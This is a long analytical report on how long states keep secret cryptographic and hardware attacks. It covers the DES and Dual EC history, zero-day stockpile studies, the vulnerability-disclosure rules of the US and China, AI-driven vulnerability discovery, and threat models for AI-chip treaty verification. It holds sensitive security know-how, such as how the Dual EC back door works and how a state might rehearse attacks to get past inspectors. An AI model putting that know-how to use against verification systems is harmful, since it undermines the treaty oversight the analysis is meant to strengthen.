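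In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads. Some patterns are more likely under some keys, so the attacker gradually learns the key. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became DES, the US government's encryption standard, with advice from the NSA. Critics suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, they found that those tables resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request, because publication would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

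DES is also evidence that the NSA didn't know about every attack, or at least didn't share what it knew. The designers had evidently not chosen the tables to resist linear cryptanalysis, a different method that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

The NSA's lead over academics in hash functions was shorter. In 1995 it replaced its first SHA design with a slightly altered one, saying only that it had found a flaw. Three years later, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux worked out an attack on the original design. Academics found a serious weakness in the replacement in 2005.

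Engineers at Bell Labs and IBM found two of these secrets, and the government then kept them from the public. A long secret lead therefore doesn't always mean that the state's scientists were ahead of everyone else.

### What outsiders found first

Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache. Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, use such traces to read data that a program shouldn't be able to see. Meltdown affected most Intel processors made since 1995. Three teams found it independently in 2017.

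Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, told The Washington Post that the NSA had not known about the flaw and had not exploited it. Joyce had run the agency's hacking division, so he was well placed to know. But he also had a reason to deny it, and officials have made false denials before. In 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA didn't knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, and the Snowden documents soon contradicted him.

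However, no leaked document or captured tool contradicts Joyce. If he was right, the NSA, the world's best-funded signals agency, missed a basic flaw in the most common processors for more than 20 years. In that case, it probably also missed Foreshadow, a related flaw that two academic teams discovered separately and used in 2018 to extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX. His denial covers only the NSA, so it isn't evidence of whether Russia or China knew.

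With Dual EC, outsiders noticed what looked like an NSA secret soon after it appeared. Dual EC was a random number generator that the US standards body, NIST, published in 2006 and that the NSA had helped to design. It keeps a secret number $s$ and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of $sQ$ and takes the first coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number. Whoever picked the points could have chosen them so that $P = dQ$ for some number $d$ known only to them. In that case

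$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an attacker has about 65,000 candidates for $sQ$. Multiplying the right one by $d$ gives the generator's next secret number, from which the attacker can compute all later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007, about 14 months after publication. Two inventors at another company had already described the possibility in a patent application. Press reports based on the Snowden documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the back door as a fact, although the NSA has never published $d$.

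The agency's advantage was a hidden number and influence over a standard, and academics could see the danger without any secret mathematics. Products still kept using Dual EC for years after the warning, and in 2012 somebody replaced the point $Q$ in Juniper firewalls, apparently to take over the back door.

Another suspected NSA secret turned out not to exist. In the late 1990s the NSA supplied the starting numbers, called seeds, for NIST's widely used elliptic curves, but it later could not explain how it had made them. Some cryptographers feared that the agency had searched for seeds that produced curves with a hidden weakness. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic recovered the method. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator initialized with the current time.

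### The joint statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

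Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They haven't published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't measure the lead even in this case.

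They also didn't name the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to infer them from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. The list includes 256-bit elliptic curves but leaves out RSA and the larger curve P-384, so he concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin reached a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quoted the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

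If Valsorda is right, Intel's enclaves have a weakness that better hardware can't fix. Intel's attestation signatures, and the certificates used to verify them, rely on a 256-bit curve. An attacker who could calculate a private key from the matching public key could forge reports without touching a chip. AMD signs its attestation reports with P-384, which should stay secure for longer. The cost of such an attack is unknown, but Valsorda thinks the agencies' wording may mean that it is barely practical and needs a lot of money, which would make a state more likely than a criminal to carry it out.

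The announcement could mean that the AI companies have overtaken the NSA. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that their progress "spooked" the agency and that officials feared China might steal the work. He also writes that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they could with enough computing power. The NSA's haste suggests that it hadn't prepared for this.

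It could also mean that the agency had just lost a secret of its own. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects the NSA had known of the weakness for at least 11 years. In 2015 the NSA dropped a 256-bit curve from its list of approved methods. From then on it required a higher security level from elliptic curves than from RSA, and told suppliers still using RSA not to spend much on switching. It said this was because quantum computers were coming, which Wang finds unconvincing because they would break RSA as well. Wang also asks how the NSA could be confident in P-384 today if it had learned of the attack only recently.

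These are fair questions, but the evidence is circumstantial. Valsorda describes P-384 as a stopgap that might be fine, so the NSA's advice doesn't require great confidence. Wang also cites the agency's resistance to hybrid encryption, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method, as a sign that it considered the curves worthless. But the new advisory allows a hybrid that includes a 256-bit curve, which Valsorda takes as support for the NSA's claim that it had only wanted to keep things simple. Odd choices by the NSA have misled people before. Critics of DES correctly suspected that the agency knew something but misjudged what it had done with the knowledge, and the odd seeds turned out to hide nothing.

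The joint statement proves that private laboratories can now make discoveries serious enough for the NSA to act on in public. It doesn't show whether the companies or the NSA knew first, because only the NSA can compare the companies' findings with its own.

The US government may also gain a lead from discoveries it did not make. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding. The government would hold secrets that a company had found, as it did with Bell Labs and IBM. Other states would have to rely on their own AI laboratories or theft.

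None of this applies directly to chips, because an AI model can do much of the work of cryptanalysis on a computer, whereas reading a key out of silicon also takes samples, instruments and laboratory time. Attacks like BadFuse, which consisted largely of analysing firmware, fall between the two, and AI could probably speed them up.

The public sees mostly the harmless results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affects any system in use. Anthropic also published an attack on some post-quantum methods that, SMBlog suggests, is far from practical, but it withheld the result that prompted a government warning.

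### Leads that nobody can count

A discovery enters the table of leads only if outsiders eventually make it too and somebody reveals when the state made it. The table is more likely to miss long leads than short ones, because a lead that began in year $s$ and lasts $L$ years can appear in a table drawn up in 2026 only if $s + L \le 2026$.

Suppose an agency has made two discoveries a year since 2000, one that stays secret for 5 years and one that stays secret for 30. The true average lead is 17.5 years, but by 2026 outsiders could know only about the five-year discoveries, so they would calculate an average of 5 years. For the same reason, most of the later leads in the table would be shorter than the earlier ones even if agencies were as far ahead as ever. Academic research in cryptography has grown greatly since the 1970s, which has probably narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from the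 table by how much.

Other omissions make states look more capable than they are. When academics discover something that no state had thought of, no agency has a file to declassify. Failed projects leave files, but governments seldom release them, and few journalists would be interested. Joyce's denial is unusual because somebody asked about a particular flaw and an official answered. An unbiased estimate would need a random sample of public discoveries and reliable information, which only the agencies could supply, about whether any state had made each one first.

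Secret leads of three years or more have therefore happened repeatedly, but we can't use these cases to estimate the probability that a state has one on a particular enclave. The product's age limits how long such a lead can be. Intel's TDX reached customers in 2023, so nobody can have had a working attack on it for 16 years, which is how long IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret. A state could have known the underlying technique for that long but would still have had to adapt it to the new chip.

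## Measurements of zero-day stockpiles

Two studies from 2017 provide most of the public data on how long a state could expect to keep a zero-day secret, though neither covers the enclaves in server chips. One tracked exploits (working attack programs) that a private group had kept to itself, and the other looked for flaws that two people had reported to the same software maker. Both are less selective than a list of famous cases because each counted what happened to a whole collection of vulnerabilities.

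### A private collection of 207 exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes a study that Ablon and Andy Bogart carried out at RAND. A research group they called BUSBY gave them data on 207 exploits and the underlying flaws, covering 2002 to 2016. According to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*, the data came from a company that sells zero-days to governments and other customers. BUSBY bought only 4% of the vulnerabilities from outsiders. The vulnerabilities affected products from 64 vendors, with Microsoft and Linux accounting for nearly half.

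Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how long an exploit lasts. In their terms, an exploit dies when its flaw becomes public or when the vendor accidentally removes the flaw while changing the code. They couldn't simply average the known lifetimes, because many exploits were still alive when the study ended, and leaving those out would have made lives look too short. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. It estimates the chance of surviving to age $t$ as

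$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of exploits known to be alive just before age $t_i$ and $d_i$ is the number that died at that age. An exploit that is still alive at the end of the study counts in $n_i$ until the age it had reached by then.

A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The average of 6.9 years is the area under an exponential curve fitted to the data. An exponential curve with that average predicts that a quarter of exploits will be lost in about two years, so it slightly overstates how well young exploits survive. The curve also extends beyond the 14 years of data, so the average is partly an extrapolation.

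The study's other main result is the collision rate, its version of the rediscovery rate. For each year, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that other people had found and published by the end of that year. They then removed those flaws, added the group's new discoveries and repeated the calculation for the next year. The median annual rate was 5.7%. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, and the rate was 40% when they treated the whole 14 years as a single interval.

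Four 90-day periods at the median collision rate of 0.87% add up to only about 3.4%, less than the annual rate. Discoveries probably come in bunches, so most short periods contain few of them and the median doesn't reflect the periods with many. An average life of 6.9 years implies that a stockpile loses about 13.5% of its exploits every year, more than twice the annual collision rate. Code changes that accidentally break exploits may explain part of that difference.

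Some people in the exploit business thought 6.9 years was far too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* includes an objection that the average is closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. A later RAND study of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities found that even the longest-lived categories averaged about three years. One to seven years therefore seems a reasonable range for software.

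### Duplicates in public bug reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counts how often a second person reported a flaw before its fix became public. It includes only high-severity and critical flaws, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where it also includes medium-severity ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
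| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

These figures are corrected ones. Shortly after the paper first appeared, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in a follow-up, *What You See Is What You Get*. The team had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports by one person. After checking the records by hand, the team lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

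In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and somebody else had rediscovered. They also withdrew this estimate in the revised paper, which says that too little is known about government-held vulnerabilities to support it.

The remaining data both undercount and overcount how often people independently find the same flaw. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. People also sometimes report the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward.

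### Why the rediscovery rates differ

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws. Most of BUSBY's were flaws that someone had thought worth turning into a working exploit, while the other dataset contained flaws that someone had reported and the maker considered serious. Easy flaws are more likely to be found twice because more people can find them. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were reported more than once, compared with 28.1% of those one level down.

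Ablon and Bogart's method also lowers the rate by letting hard-to-find flaws accumulate. Flaws that are easy to find soon become public and leave the pool, but the rest are counted again every year.

The time limits have the opposite effect and probably lowered the rediscovery rates that Herr and colleagues found. In the bug records, a rediscovery can be observed only until the maker publishes a fix, because few people report a flaw that is already fixed. One person connected with OpenSSL said that this window could be as short as seven days. Even so, Herr and colleagues found rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months, and they rejected RAND's figure of under 1% for that period as too low.

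Neither study measures how often two states find the same flaw and both keep it secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, makes this criticism of the RAND study and notes that American agencies and their rivals may look for flaws in quite different places. A flaw that the NSA and Chinese intelligence both held in secret would count as undiscovered in RAND's data.

These rates also don't show whether states had the published enclave attacks first. RAND measured how often outsiders find what a private group already has, but we would need to know how often a private group already has what outsiders find. Suppose a state holds 20 flaws, outsiders find 1,000 in a year, and one flaw is on both lists. Outsiders have rediscovered 5% of the state's stockpile, but the state already knew about only 0.1% of what they found. A low rediscovery rate suggests that a state could keep an enclave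 attack secret for years, but it isn't evidence that the state had TEE.fail before Georgia Tech did.

### The American and Chinese rules

When a US agency finds a zero-day, officials from several departments use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying and law enforcement. The government acknowledged the process in 2014, after the press reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, which the agency denied.

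The first official annual figures cover fiscal year 2023. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities. Of these, 29 were new that year and 10 were ones the government had reviewed in earlier years and reconsidered. The appendix doesn't give the number the government kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't collect figures on how many of the disclosed flaws vendors fixed.

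Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that the classified version also gives Congress the number of vulnerabilities that agencies submitted for review and the number that they excluded through loopholes in the process. One loophole covers flaws obtained from a company or foreign partner under an agreement that forbids disclosure.

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. If that proportion applied to the 29 new disclosures in 2023, the government kept about three new flaws that year. If each lasted 6.9 years, it would hold about 20 at a time. This estimate is very rough and leaves out everything that bypassed the review. In 2016 researchers at Columbia University estimated that the NSA had dozens, while the Benton Institute's article mentions experts who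 thought the government had about 200. An agency with a high disclosure rate can still have a powerful stockpile if it discloses many minor flaws and keeps the few best ones.

Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

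There are no public figures on how many of the reports China has used for spying, but in an earlier case it reportedly used a researcher's findings this way. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher won a hacking contest in China with an attack on the iPhone. US officials cited by MIT Technology Review in 2021 said Chinese intelligence used the attack against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019.

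A two-day reporting rule could be particularly useful against enclaves because hardware makers keep flaws confidential for months. Intel and AMD knew about Battering RAM about seven months before the public did. If the rule applies to them because they sell in China, the ministry could have learned of the attack almost as early as they did. It isn't publicly known whether they reported it. In 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers about Meltdown and Spectre before it told the US government. A state can therefore learn of an enclave attack several months before the public without discovering it itself.

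### Buying and stealing exploits

States can also buy exploits. According to Ablon and Bogart's report, as quoted in blkstone's post *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017), governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most exploits, and very few sold for as much as $1 million. One firm said it charged three to five times the prices published by Zerodium, a well-known broker.

Brokers have since advertised much higher prices. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for tools that could take over an iPhone or Android phone. That is an advertised offer, and *What Is a Bug Worth?* treats the prices governments actually pay as something to be inferred. If the prices actually paid have risen too, this suggests that good phone exploits have become scarce, which is hard to reconcile with every major agency having plenty of them. Public price lists mostly cover phones,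 browsers and messaging apps, so they give little idea of what an enclave attack would cost.

Exploits can also leak from the companies that make them. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker. The company had intended them only for the US government and selected allies.

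The best-known theft is the one by the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group that began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. Its largest release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a fix a month before the release, apparently after the NSA warned it, but many Windows users hadn't installed it. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack that May, and Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya in June.

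This leak offers a rare look at how often outsiders find vulnerabilities that a state keeps secret. Herr and colleagues note that only one of five serious vulnerabilities in the release, or 20%, had previously been discovered by someone else, though they advise scepticism about the figure. They are right, because with five cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The five may also be unrepresentative, since nobody outside the NSA knows what else the agency held.

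At least one rival had some of these tools before the public did. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of the NSA's tools in March 2016, five months before the first leak. Symantec thought the group might have observed an attack and copied the tools from it. A state that uses an exploit risks giving it away, but a prover that extracted keys from its own chips would not run this risk, because the attack would happen inside its building.

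### A simple model of an enclave stockpile

Suppose a state finds $r$ usable enclave attacks a year, and each stays secret and working for $L$ years on average. In the long run it will hold an average of $rL$ attacks. If the discoveries are independent and come at random times, the number it holds at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with that average, so the chance that it holds none is $e^{-rL}$. Therefore

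$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-rL}.$$

With RAND's figure of $L = 6.9$, a state that finds one attack every two years ($r = 0.5$) holds 3.45 on average and has at least one about 97% of the time. If it finds one every 20 years ($r = 0.05$), the probability falls to 29%.

| Attacks found per year | $L$ = 1 year | $L$ = 3 years | $L$ = 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 50% |
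| 0.5 | 39% | 78% | 97% |
| 2 | 86% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The formula depends only on the product of $r$ and $L$. The software studies narrow $L$ to a range of about one to seven, but nobody outside a state's agencies can observe $r$, which could be zero. Almost any conclusion about the stockpile therefore depends mainly on the value assumed for $r$.

$r$ can be roughly estimated in two ways. Between the start of 2025 and May 2026, university and institute researchers published four attacks that defeated some form of enclave attestation or stole the keys behind it: Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and BadFuse. A state laboratory working at about a fifth of that pace would have an $r$ of 0.5 or slightly more. BUSBY accumulated about 15 exploits a year, so a similar group working full-time on enclaves would reach 0.5 even if each attack took 30 times as much effort as one of BUSBY's exploits.

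These comparisons apply only to a state that is trying to develop attacks. If an agency has nobody working on the problem, $r$ is close to zero. Few real programmes would have a rate of 0.05, because hardly any agency would keep funding a team that succeeded once in 20 years. Someone could still get 0.05 by averaging, for example over a 10% chance that a state has a programme with $r = 0.5$ and a 90% chance that it has none. The probability that the state holds an attack is then 10% of 97%, or about 10%. Putting the average rate into the formula gives 29%, about three times the correct figure.

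The model also assumes that the search has been going on for much longer than $L$. Intel's TDX has been on sale for only about three years. If a state began looking when it came out, and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the average number it holds after $t$ years is

$$rL\left(1 - e^{-t/L}\right).$$

After three years, the probabilities for $L = 6.9$ fall from 97% to 70% and from 29% to 11%. A state could have started earlier if it had stolen the design or obtained test samples, or if an attack on an older product still worked.

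A more serious problem is that discoveries are linked, as when BadRAM led to Battering RAM and WireTap to TEE.fail. Suppose a state still finds 0.5 attacks a year on average, but in groups of five that depend on the same weakness, so one fix stops all five. It then makes only one breakthrough every 10 years on average, and its chance of holding at least one attack is $1 - e^{-0.69}$, or 50%, instead of 97%. It still holds 3.45 attacks on average, so when it has any, it has about seven.

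A state may be able to attack enclaves from two companies with one technique, so a verifier that uses one as a backup for the other may get less protection than if the attacks were unrelated. TEE.fail defeated enclaves from Intel and AMD with the same interposer because both companies had made the same choice about memory encryption.

### What AI does to a stockpile

AI can help a state find more flaws, which raises $r$ in the model. It also helps everyone else find and fix the flaws the state already holds, which lowers $L$.

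Suppose that in RAND's data rediscovery removes about 5.9% of the stockpile a year, measured as a continuous rate, and other causes remove another 8.6%. If AI makes both the state and outsiders ten times faster at finding flaws, rediscovery rises to 59% while the other causes stay the same. An average exploit then lasts about 18 months instead of 6.9 years, but the state finds ten times as many, so its stockpile roughly doubles. If outsiders become 100 times faster and the state only ten, exploits last about two months and the stockpile shrinks to a quarter of its original size. Whether the stockpile grows or shrinks therefore depends on who gains more speed. The calculation assumes that there are always more flaws to find, which wouldn't be true of a small, well-checked program.

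The increase in discovery is already very large. At a 2026 Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, one speaker described a software company that had dealt with about 50 new exploitable flaws two years earlier. With Anthropic's Mythos model, it was now finding 40 a day, roughly 300 times as many. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed company, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds a measurable change in the pace of discovery and exploitation, based on disclosure statistics.

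AI also seems to find the kinds of flaws that agencies want. Citing the same research, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. When a company fixes such a flaw, it may unknowingly disable a tool that a state has used for years. Ofonagoro (2026) expects such fixes to reduce the supply of exploits available to governments, in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*.

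A state can still use a flaw until the company fixes it and customers install the fix. The company described at the panel had fewer people to fix flaws than two years earlier. The US government has started a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

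States can also exploit flaws between disclosure and repair. Google has observed Chinese spying groups getting better at developing exploits quickly and passing them to one another. An agency that can turn a newly published flaw into a working exploit within days has less need for a secret stockpile, at least against targets that are slow to update.

State-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia have also used AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. The exploit in the headline came from criminals, and Google stopped it before they could use it widely. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run without supervision. American and British government testers rated its hacking abilities well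 below those of the best recent models. A state that relied on such a model would work more slowly than one with access to the leading systems, but it could work in secret.

AI is probably both adding to and depleting stockpiles of exploits for ordinary software, as new exploits become easier to find and old ones become less dependable. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects widespread vulnerabilities to drive security incidents again in the near term, as they did in the early 2000s. In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Healey (2026) call for changes to the process by which the US government keeps vulnerabilities. These are forecasts and policy arguments, and no state has published figures showing whether its stockpile has grown or shrunk.

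For enclaves, AI helps more with firmware attacks like BadFuse than with laboratory work, so a state's secret physical attacks may outlast its secret firmware attacks. Intel and AMD can also search their own firmware for flaws using the original source code and circuit designs, which most outsiders have to reconstruct. This gives them an advantage if they can repair the flaws they find.

### Applying software figures to enclaves

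Ablon warns that the RAND results apply only to similar collections, and an enclave attack differs from a Windows exploit in ways that affect both $r$ and $L$. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant differences in lifetime between kinds of flaws, probably because they had too few cases. Their data therefore provide no correction factor for hardware.

Hardware attacks might stay secret for longer than software exploits because fewer people look for them and the search requires equipment. Manufacturers can't fix some hardware flaws with an update, and an accidental code change, which disables some software exploits, can't remove a flaw in silicon. If an update can't fix the flaw, the attack keeps working until the owner replaces the chip, which may take five years or more in a data centre.

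But an attack can still work after it stops being secret. Once researchers publish it, a verifier can refuse to trust the affected chip, even if the manufacturer never fixes the flaw. For a treaty, $L$ should measure the time until the verifier finds out, which depends on how many other people are looking. Enclaves attract a lot of attention for such a specialised target, and more than one team has found several of their important flaws. Two teams discovered Foreshadow, and the Belgian and American groups built their DDR4 interposers independently in the same year.

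Herr and colleagues' Android data include another example. In 2015 Gal Beniamini found a flaw in the enclave that Qualcomm builds into its phone chips. Qualcomm's staff had also found it and reported it to Google. Beniamini later used it in an attack that extracted the keys protecting Android's disk encryption. These cases suggest that enclave flaws don't always stay secret for years, but we can't calculate a rediscovery rate from them, because nobody knows how many enclave flaws only one group has found.

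No leaked or captured state collection is publicly known to contain an attack on SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. These collections include the Shadow Brokers' files, the CIA hacking documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 and the tools that Kaspersky analysed. They are limited evidence that states lack such attacks, because most of the material is too old. The newest Shadow Brokers tools date from about 2013, two years before the first SGX processors. The CIA documents run to 2016, before SEV-SNP appeared in 2021 and TDX in 2023. The more recent captured tools came from phones, where an attack on a server enclave would have been useless.

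Phones are a partial exception. Apple's iPhones contain a separate security processor, called the Secure Enclave, which limits how quickly anyone can guess the passcode. Since 2018, police forces have bought a device called GrayKey that guesses passcodes much faster than those limits should allow. Its makers haven't explained how it works, and guessing a passcode is different from forging an attestation. Still, governments have been able to buy a tool that defeats one of the enclave's protections.

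Treaty parties can't observe $r$, the rate at which a state finds attacks, but they could shorten $L$, the average time an attack stays secret, by paying outsiders to attack the chosen hardware and by replacing it on a fixed schedule. Baker and colleagues recommend such testing and suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest could do it. If testing reduced $L$ from 6.9 years to one year, a state that found an attack every two years would hold an attack 39% of the time instead of 97%. Testing by an intelligence agency would help only if the agency reported what it found.

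## Threat models: what a state under inspection could and could not use

A state may have a secret attack on an enclave and still be unable to use it under a treaty, because it has to get past the inspectors as well as the chip, and do so often enough to make cheating worthwhile. Outsiders can't see which attacks a state has, so designers of verification systems write a threat model, which describes an imagined opponent, and design the system to withstand that opponent.

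### How proposals describe a state attacker

The best-known threat model comes from a RAND report (2024) on protecting AI companies' models from theft. It sorts attackers into five classes, with OC5 at the top. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to stop OC5 attackers. It describes such an attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art", who work for years with up to $1 billion and use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

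At $150,000 a year each, 1,000 people would use up $1 billion in under seven years. The American project in the leaked 2013 budget had about 200 staff and 50 target products, so OC5 means roughly five times that staff working on a single target. That is a large effort, but a leading power could afford it for a target it cared about.

These figures are rough averages of expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, six of them government specialists in information security. The experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed at each of 38 kinds of attack. They agreed much less about the two strongest classes than about ordinary hackers. Their estimates also varied especially widely for side-channel attacks, which include power analysis and TEE.fail. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers and attacks that matter most here.

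RAND's method may also push the scores up slightly. RAND disregarded the view that an attack was infeasible when there were known cases of it, but no public case could show that an attack is beyond a state's abilities.

Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this testimony, and it covers attacks of every kind, most of which presumably didn't involve opening chips.

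Writers on treaty verification and chip controls describe the state attacker in their own ways. Petrie and Aarne propose flexHEG, a separate processor in a protective enclosure that monitors an AI chip and reports on its use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of tiny circuits that disable a chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a system that records a data centre's network traffic. Surveys of the options by Ansari and by Baker and colleagues describe the attacker more briefly.

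| Source | Attacker | Assumed resources | Secret or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND; Thiergart and colleagues | A leading cyber power stealing from an AI company | About 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion | Secret |
| Petrie and Aarne | A treaty party | Hundreds of specialists and influence over design and manufacture; thousands of experts if it breaks the treaty openly | Either |
| Petrie | Mainly a project with no state behind it; a state as the harder case | $1 billion for the project; no figure for the state | Project secret, state open |
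| Baker and colleagues | A state determined to hide violations | No figure | Secret |
| Ansari | A state, as the highest of three tiers | Chip failure-analysis laboratories; no budget given | Mainly secret |
| Cankaya | A government colluding with all its companies | The world's most advanced cyber abilities; no budget given | Secret |

RAND and Petrie both describe an attacker with $1 billion, but RAND's attacker (OC5) is a leading state, while Petrie's is a secret project without a leading state behind it. An OC5 attacker might therefore still break a chip that met Petrie's main goal.

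The descriptions also aren't independent of one another. Thiergart and colleagues take theirs from RAND, three of the Baker report's five authors work there, and Petrie wrote or co-wrote two of the others. Cankaya calls the working paper's threat model under-developed and asks security specialists for help with it. Their agreement that states are formidable therefore adds little to the evidence from experiments and leaks.

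### What a treaty party has that academics lack

RAND mostly assumes that the attackers are foreign spies trying to get into a building they don't control. It warns that its analysis understates the danger to organisations whose own government is the attacker. A state under treaty inspection is in an even stronger position than such a government because it owns the building.

University teams also own the machines they attack, but usually only a few. A prover with thousands of machines can ruin some while developing an attack, then test it on hundreds more to measure how often it fails. It can also build a copy of the verification system, with the same seals, cameras and inspection routines, and rehearse the attack in secret. Cankaya expects a state to use only attacks that have proved reliable in such tests.

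A team needs many rehearsals to establish that an attack is reliable. If inspectors would notice the tampering on 1% of machines, the team would get through 300 rehearsals undetected only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of 300 is good evidence that the risk is below 1%. A state could run that many rehearsals, but its copy of the inspection might not match the real one. If the verifier keeps some checks secret, or changes them from time to time, the state cannot be sure that the two match.

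Petrie and Aarne point out that states under inspection may also take part in designing and making a flexHEG device. One of them could steer the enclosure towards a design that a particular laser can defeat, and the others might never notice. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither would be attacking an enclosure it had designed. They don't recommend this for the processor inside, because a hidden flaw there could let one bloc interfere with the other's computing.

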